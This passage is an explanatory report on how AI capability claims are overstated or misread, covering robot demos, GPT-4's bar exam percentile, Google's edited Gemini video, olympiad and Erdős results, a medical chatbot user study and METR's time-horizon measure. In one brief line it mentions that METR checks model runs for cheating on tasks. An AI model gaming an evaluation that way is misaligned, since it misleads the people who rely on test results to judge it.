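In one test, again with a shirt, π0.7 controlled a pair of heavy industrial arms on which Physical Intelligence had collected no laundry data. It folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and made three attempts each, succeeded 80.6% of the time. But the experts had never folded a shirt with these arms and had no practice beforehand. They would presumably have done much better with their own hands, so a headline saying that the robot folds shirts as well as experts do would be misleading. The shirt also lay flat on the table at the start, not crumpled in a basket. The comparison does suggest that some of the robot's failures came from the arms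 and not the software, since skilled people failed about as often with the same equipment.

A video could easily hide the human help a robot needs on longer tasks. The robot model π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to coach it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The arms moved without an operator, but the person decided what they should do next. In the same paper, Ai and colleagues trained a second model on the coaching instructions. It replaced the coach on five tasks and did roughly as well, so π0.7 no longer needed a person to guide it, at least for tasks that a person had already coached.

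The paper also says it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the robot. The training data are so extensive that they may contain similar tasks under other names, and they include videos of people using similar appliances. Saying that a robot has "never seen" a task therefore means only that nobody deliberately collected robot data for it.

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can affect a robot's performance as much as an unfamiliar kitchen. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares three systems on a real robot, with five trials for each of twelve tasks. One of the systems is π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model.

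| Type of request | Example | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | Put the computer mouse on the plate | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Describes the object | Pick the thing that controls a cursor | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Requires a comparison or condition | Pick the smallest object | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

π0.5 could fetch objects on request in the first set of trials, and someone who watched only those might never have suspected that it would fail every time the request became indirect. Watching only the other two sets might have suggested that robots could not handle indirect requests, although Pigey, the paper's own system, handled every one. π0.7 also improves greatly on π0.5 with indirect requests, such as for the object one would use to eat soup.

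The evidence for Google DeepMind's robots is narrower. Rivière and Denain say its Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables at the front panel of a computer, but they cite no success rate. They add that no robot has attempted the full job of connecting the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the cables bend. Among household tasks, they consider laundry and tidying the closest to real use, because Physical Intelligence's models have managed both tasks in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects.

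The robots that already do useful work mostly operate in places that suit them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* likewise reports that many robots work in factories, warehouses and hospitals, where engineers give each one a single job.

Pessimistic figures also need to be reported with their test conditions. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* contrasts two results from a Stanford report, 89.4% success on a benchmark of short tasks and 12.4% on one built around 1,000 household activities. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so the 88% failure rate was not measured in real homes. The gap mainly reflects how much harder long household tasks are than short ones, though the article presents it as the difference between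 the laboratory and the living room.

In an interview with Scientific American, one roboticist cut a forecast for the arrival of home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six because of recent demonstrations. The researcher had not expected a robot to do anything useful in a human space so soon, "even as a demo", but still worries that a humanoid falls over when it loses power, which a successful video will not show.

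## What do language models' exam scores, contest results and product videos establish?

Developers often introduce a new language model with its scores on exams written for people. Readers can misread these scores, although the scores seem harder to misread than a robot video because the questions and the pass mark are usually public. The meaning of a score depends on who else took the exam, how the testers prompted the model and who graded the answers. An exam can also leave out a part of the job that readers take for granted.

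### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score in the top 10%. ABA Journal ran the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. A Forbes headline said GPT-4 beat 90% of "lawyers", though most people who sit the exam are not lawyers yet.

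The exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, well above the 270 that most states using the exam require and Arizona's high threshold of 273.

The percentile was much less well supported. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure fits a chart that Illinois published for its own, similar exam in February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below candidates overall, so the same 298 points rank lower against other groups.

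| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The overall figure for candidates who passed follows from the one for all first-time candidates. By Martínez's estimate, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69 in every hundred who pass, GPT-4 therefore beat 31, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which its own conversion table assigns to a score of 300.)

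Even the score for the written part is uncertain. The researchers who ran the test graded the essays themselves, without the official marking guide or official graders' training, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. If they graded nine points too generously, the essays would rank at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates instead of the 42nd. The researchers have rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. A grading error would have to be enormous to turn the pass into a fail.

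Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. But GPT-4's score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when the prompt contained little more than the question to 79.5% when it also contained detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles, a gap nearly as large as the drop from OpenAI's percentile figure to Martínez's.

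GPT-4 passed the exam but did not outperform nine-tenths of lawyers. It was weakest on the essays, which Martínez considers closest to lawyers' daily work. The pace of progress was still impressive, since the previous model, GPT-3.5, would have ranked at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

### The Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google promoted its new Gemini models with a video in which a person draws, handles objects and talks with a model that seems to be watching. No such conversation took place. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that Google told Bloomberg it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The voice in the video was reading those prompts. In one scene the model appears to track a ball hidden under one of three cups. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that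 Google had told the model where the ball was and then shown it pictures of the cups changing places.

Google disclosed in a footnote to the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The footnote did not mention the stills or the typed prompts, which Google described in a separate blog post, *How it's Made* (2023). Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real" (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That is defensible if it means that Gemini produced the answers. But a model watching live video also has to work out which moments matter, quickly enough to keep a conversation going, and whoever picked the stills had already done that for Gemini.

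About a year later, in December 2024, OpenAI let paying users talk to ChatGPT about live video from their phone cameras, and Google brought the same feature to its Gemini app in the spring of 2025. Viewers who thought Gemini could already do this in 2023 were wrong, but the video's editing did not mean that the ability was far off.

### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school-age mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. Two distinguished mathematicians marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

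In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) reported two large departures from those rules. People had translated the problems by hand into a formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. The translation helped substantially, because an expert has to understand exactly what a problem asks before translating it, and contestants have to work that out for themselves.

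Both restrictions were gone a year later. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that in July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini had both read the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language, within the four and a half hours. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an OpenAI model earned the same score on the same five problems. Someone who had discounted the 2024 result because of the translation and the three days would have had to abandon both objections.

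Some differences from the human contest remained. Willison describes the Gemini system as a custom research model, so the public could not use it at the time. According to Maginative, it also explored many possible solutions at once. The limit of four and a half hours restricts how long a person can think, but not how much computation a company can run in parallel. The result therefore showed what the model could do in the time allowed, but not what it would cost.

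*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who warn against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from olympiad problems, because an expert also needs common sense and adaptability. Olympiad problems have short solutions that the setters already know, while a researcher may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. In 2025, the contest result alone could not show whether models could also do research.

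### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, maintains a website that records which of them are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how a claim about these problems grew in October 2025. Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had helped to identify ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

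Bloom replied that this was a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already had the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on the website means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Sellke's wording fit that meaning, but Weil's did not, and Weil deleted the post.

Some of the criticism then went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". According to Bloom, GPT-5 had supplied references, which Weil then presented as discoveries in his post. Finding a forgotten proof, perhaps in an old paper that uses different terms, also helps mathematicians, though far less than proving something new.

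By early 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accepted that language models had produced correct proofs for a few open problems, including some of Erdős's. They argued that these successes mostly came from searching through and recombining existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

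A proof that recombines known techniques is still more than a reference to somebody else's paper. Weil's post was false when it appeared, but anyone who concluded from its failure that language models could only look things up was proved wrong within months.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn, much as Brooks did, against inferring general ability from success at particular tasks. Mathematics is an unusual field to generalise from, because a proof is either valid or not, whoever reads it. In many other jobs the result also depends on what a person tells the system and how they use its reply.

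### Medical advice with a real user

Language models have passed medical licensing exams for several years. These exams can leave out the skill of interviewing a patient because human candidates have usually learned it in other parts of their training by the time they qualify. A language model with the same mark has not had that training.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people consult a model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a terrible headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, which could range from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

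The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a chat window connected to a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

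| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

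heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, significantly more often than the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

Models working alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with participants they mentioned one only about 69% of the time, often because people had left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was or how bad it was. Two others described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark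 room.

About half of the remaining successes did not carry over from the conversation to the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list when working alone had a better chance of a match. But this cannot explain why people did worse with a chatbot than with a search engine, since the same rule applied to both.

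Two easier tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it in the study scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios than people did.

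The main difference from the olympiad is that the medical exam involves no user, so a higher mark cannot show whether conversations with users have improved. At the olympiad, formal translation and extra days helped systems attempt the same six problems as the contestants, so better systems could do without that help, and everyone could see when they did. The three models in the medical study already scored 95% on naming conditions when working alone. A perfect model would have added only five points there, while about 60 points were lost between the model and the person's final answer. A better model might well recover many of those points by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation, but only a test with users can show whether it does.

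The study is also a restricted demonstration. Its participants acted out written cases, mostly common ones, and were neither ill nor frightened. It ran from August to October 2024, so all three models were out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that newer models might do better, but they are much less careful on their project's website, where they write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a search engine or their own judgment. The first statement generalizes from three 2024 models to all chatbots. The second is true for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek help, which the groups did equally well. Reuters' headline, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), is closer to the finding, though it also leaves out the models' age.

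### Newer models and real patients

Most studies of newer models give the model written cases directly. For *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, other medical care or none. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same question in 42% of cases.

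OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Some of these failures may come from the tests themselves. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared an exam-style format with messages written the way patients write, and five current models were 6.4 percentage points better at judging urgency from the patient-style messages. An exam can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. That study also had no human participants, so it does not test whether people would give the model the right details or follow its advice.

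A registered trial that Syfrah lists comes closer to the Oxford design. Its participants answer questions about diagnosis and urgency unaided, then consult one of two DeepSeek models and answer again. One model, r1, dates from early 2025 but is a reasoning model, unlike any of the Oxford models.

Google has tested a chatbot with real patients. It took medical histories from 98 people seeking care at one hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The chatbot had to draw out the kind of information that many of the Oxford participants had failed to volunteer. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot left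 patients better off, or how the conversations would have gone without a physician watching.

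## What does the METR time horizon measure, and how has it been misread?

Exam marks and most other benchmark scores are hard to convert into an amount of work. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a measure in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows the best models' horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

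The chart became one of the best known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have "posted and reposted to death" screenshots of it. A time horizon in hours is easy to remember, but it means little unless readers know which tasks were used and which people were timed on them.

### From timed people to a number of hours

For most of 2026, METR's published figures came from a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each comes with instructions and a program that marks the answer as a pass or a fail. One long task, described on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

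METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and records each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in two, four and eight hours, its length is four hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. A fourth engineer who gives up does not affect the figure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate.

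Each model then attempts the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, with software tools but no human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that staff check suspicious runs for cheating before counting the passes.

Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The formula in Barry's March 2026 note for METR is equivalent to:

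*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any *β*. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

Suppose a model's best fit is *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, and its successor has the same *β* but twice the horizon.

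| Time a person needs | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Success rate, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which it reads off the same curve. For the older model in the table, it is one hour, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real curves can be much flatter. Barry's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

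### What people take the hours to mean

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, listed common misreadings of the time horizon in a January 2026 note for METR. The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a person would need, used as a measure of how difficult the task is. Many people think they are the time a model can work unaided. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

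A model with a four-hour horizon in the table still fails one in five of the one-hour tasks, so others misread the horizon when they take it to mean that any shorter task can be delegated. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. METR cannot measure the time horizon at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them, whereas METR had about 230 tasks in total.

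A model with a 50% success rate can also be consistent on many individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could safely delegate those, but they couldn't identify them from the horizon.

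The subject of the tasks matters even more than their length. When METR applied the same method to other subjects, it found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to three to seven and a half minutes of visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

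Press reports and social media posts often don't say what doubled. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly describes the chart as an assessment of software development, but attributes to METR the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of software task that models completed half the time doubled over that period. In the table, doubling the horizon reduces the failure rate on one-hour tasks from 20% to 11% and raises the success rate on four-hour tasks by a third.

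*The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus, 2025) quotes a post predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest cognitive tasks" that take more than an hour. METR's tasks are mostly tidy software tasks, so the post extended the result to other subjects and to messier work. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) describes optimists who use METR's chart as evidence that machines will soon match skilled people at most work, worriers who see in it a coming catastrophe, and chief executives who change strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

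METR's staff have tried to correct these readings. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine's reporter Grace Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph", as Derek Thompson recounts. Kwa told the magazine to expect the caveats to get stripped out.

### How precise the figures are

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by drawing many random samples from its own tasks and results and fitting the curve to each one. In the January note, Kwa admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR then enlarged the task suite. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate barely changed,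 at about 4.9 hours, while the interval narrowed to between 2.7 and 10.4 hours.

The interval widened again for the next model, Opus 4.6, to between 5.3 and 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central figure of 12 hours literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and METR had often had to guess how long those would take people. Later in 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

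When a model passes most of the tasks, a few results can change its time horizon by hours. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry found that almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

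The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results can lower the estimated horizon. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the original data, a few failures on very easy tasks made the curve slope more gently, so it stayed above 50% for longer tasks. There were no tasks over 30 hours long, where failures could have lowered the curve.

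These problems matter much less for the trend than for any one model. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) estimates that horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is more than 14 doublings, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only one doubling. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of models released since 2023 on the enlarged suite, and combined them with the old figures for earlier models, the doubling time was again 196 days.

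The chart is therefore good evidence of fast progress over several years, but poor evidence that one new model is better than another. Kwa writes in the note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### When maintainers judge the code

METR's scoring programs check whether code does what the task asked. A maintainer, who decides which changes to accept into a software project, also has to consider whether other people can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions.

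METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments using SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems reported to open-source projects and automated tests check the fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, for poor code quality and breaches of convention.

SWE-bench is a separate set of tasks, so halving METR's horizons would not reliably correct for this. The effect could be much larger or much smaller. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work by the model with the four-hour horizon, at every task length, its success rate on 15-minute tasks would fall from 94% to 47%, and it would not reach 50% at any length on the curve. If the rejections fell mainly on the longest tasks, the horizon would shrink much less. The meaning of a horizon therefore depends on what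 counts as success.

A rejected change may still be useful, since renaming some variables and adding a missing test is less work for a maintainer than starting from nothing. Maintainers also reject working code written by people. But a manager who reads a 50% horizon as the point where half the work is ready to use will find that less than half is. METR similarly warns that agents' performance on its own tasks "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of having a program score it.

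### Criticism of the tasks and the people

Critics often object that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, so that they are fair to both people and models. But most paid work depends on earlier conversations, other people's preferences and familiarity with a particular project. METR agrees with much of this criticism. It found in its original paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knows the code might need far less time.

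Kwa adds that automatic scoring probably overestimates how well models perform in real work. AI companies train models heavily on problems that a program can score, and these include any task METR can score automatically. To avoid the overestimate, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which Kwa considers hard.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's data, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios reflect both the difference in tasks and any error in the extrapolation, which used an index of other benchmarks to estimate what METR would have found. A large gap is consistent with METR's earlier statement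 that it expected horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This challenge is more serious because METR defends its trend much more firmly than its individual estimates. Four months at one company is too short to settle the question, but if progress on real work continued to lag, the doubling time on METR's tasks would be a poor guide to how quickly jobs might change.

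Another objection is to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 models. They found that tasks that took people longer were harder for the models, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Human time also tracks difficulty fairly well above 30 minutes, where all the recent leading models are.

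A model's time horizon also depends on whom METR times. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR had timed only those engineers, the recorded time for every task would have been shorter, and so would every model's horizon. Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, shortens the horizons, since an engineer who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than six hours. Kwa defends the omission by saying that contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons.

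ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how much these choices matter. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

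An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make long tasks look too short and growth look too slow. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham worries that METR had to estimate the lengths of most of the longer tasks, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025. Barry thinks METR has probably overestimated the lengths of most of the longest tasks, and that correcting this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

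### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks by building more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

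Even before this update, horizons had outpaced the original trend. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached about three hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide interval that started at 5.3 hours. People who dismissed the chart in 2025 because its tasks were narrow were right that they were narrow, but would have badly underestimated how quickly models improved at them.

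Kinniment and colleagues also included work that a program cannot easily mark. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them. A model that can complete a day's well-specified programming may still be little help in deciding what to program.

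## Where do the conditions get lost between the test and the reader?

METR publishes its caveats, but Kwa still expected them to get stripped out. The conditions for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand were lost between the paper and the announcement, and those for OpenAI Five were lost between the article and the headline. To find out where conditions usually get lost, researchers have to compare many results with their retellings, and most who have done this studied health news.

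### From the paper to the news story

Some of the caution disappears within the paper itself, because authors tend to cover a result's weaknesses in the discussion section, while many readers see only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model read 14,149 articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each one claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. One model gave all the ratings, so people might judge the same articles differently, and one publisher owns all the journals.

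A paper's wording can also mislead. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that AI hype starts partly with researchers, citing a DeepMind paper on Go that described its system as working "without human knowledge". In the paper, the phrase meant the system had learned without records of human games. Someone who comes across it elsewhere may not realise that people designed the system and gave it the rules. Thais gives examples but no count, so the essay cannot show how common the problem is.

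The best-known count comes from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), which collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in one of three ways. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher rates of cancer, a story saying wine "might increase cancer risk" was exaggerated because it suggested a cause.

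| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release that exaggerated in the same way. Journalists added much less exaggeration than people often assume. Scientists approve most university press releases before publication, and Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mainly responsible.

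The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some papers may be easy to overstate, in which case a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so this probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

Exaggeration did not clearly attract more coverage. Newspapers and websites covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without, a gap that could be due to chance, and the results for the other two kinds of exaggeration were similar. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect were covered more often than those without (69% against 51%), but few releases had such a caveat, and this difference could also be due to chance. Press officers may therefore have been leaving out caveats for no benefit, a possibility that researchers later tested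 in trials. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a later fall in overstated causal claims, which suggests the habit may be possible to change.

These percentages should not be applied to AI. A university press office usually writes about a paper that outside experts have reviewed, while an AI company often writes the paper, the announcement and the video script itself. Sometimes there is no paper at all, as with Tesla's shirt video. The company also sells the product, so it has a stronger commercial motive to exaggerate, but critics can reply to its posts within hours, as they did to Weil's claim about the Erdős problems. Of the three kinds of exaggeration, the step from animals to people is closest to the problem with AI demonstrations, because a film set substitutes for a home in roughly the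 way that a mouse substitutes for a patient.

The developer's own announcement is probably worth checking in other cases too before blaming the press. The title of OpenAI's announcement about OpenAI Five also left out the limit on heroes.

### Summaries written by language models

Many people now have a language model summarise a paper or draft a briefing from it, which adds another retelling. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether ten models broadened the conclusions of scientific abstracts and articles when summarising them. Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries for three changes: from a statement about a particular group to one about a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation.

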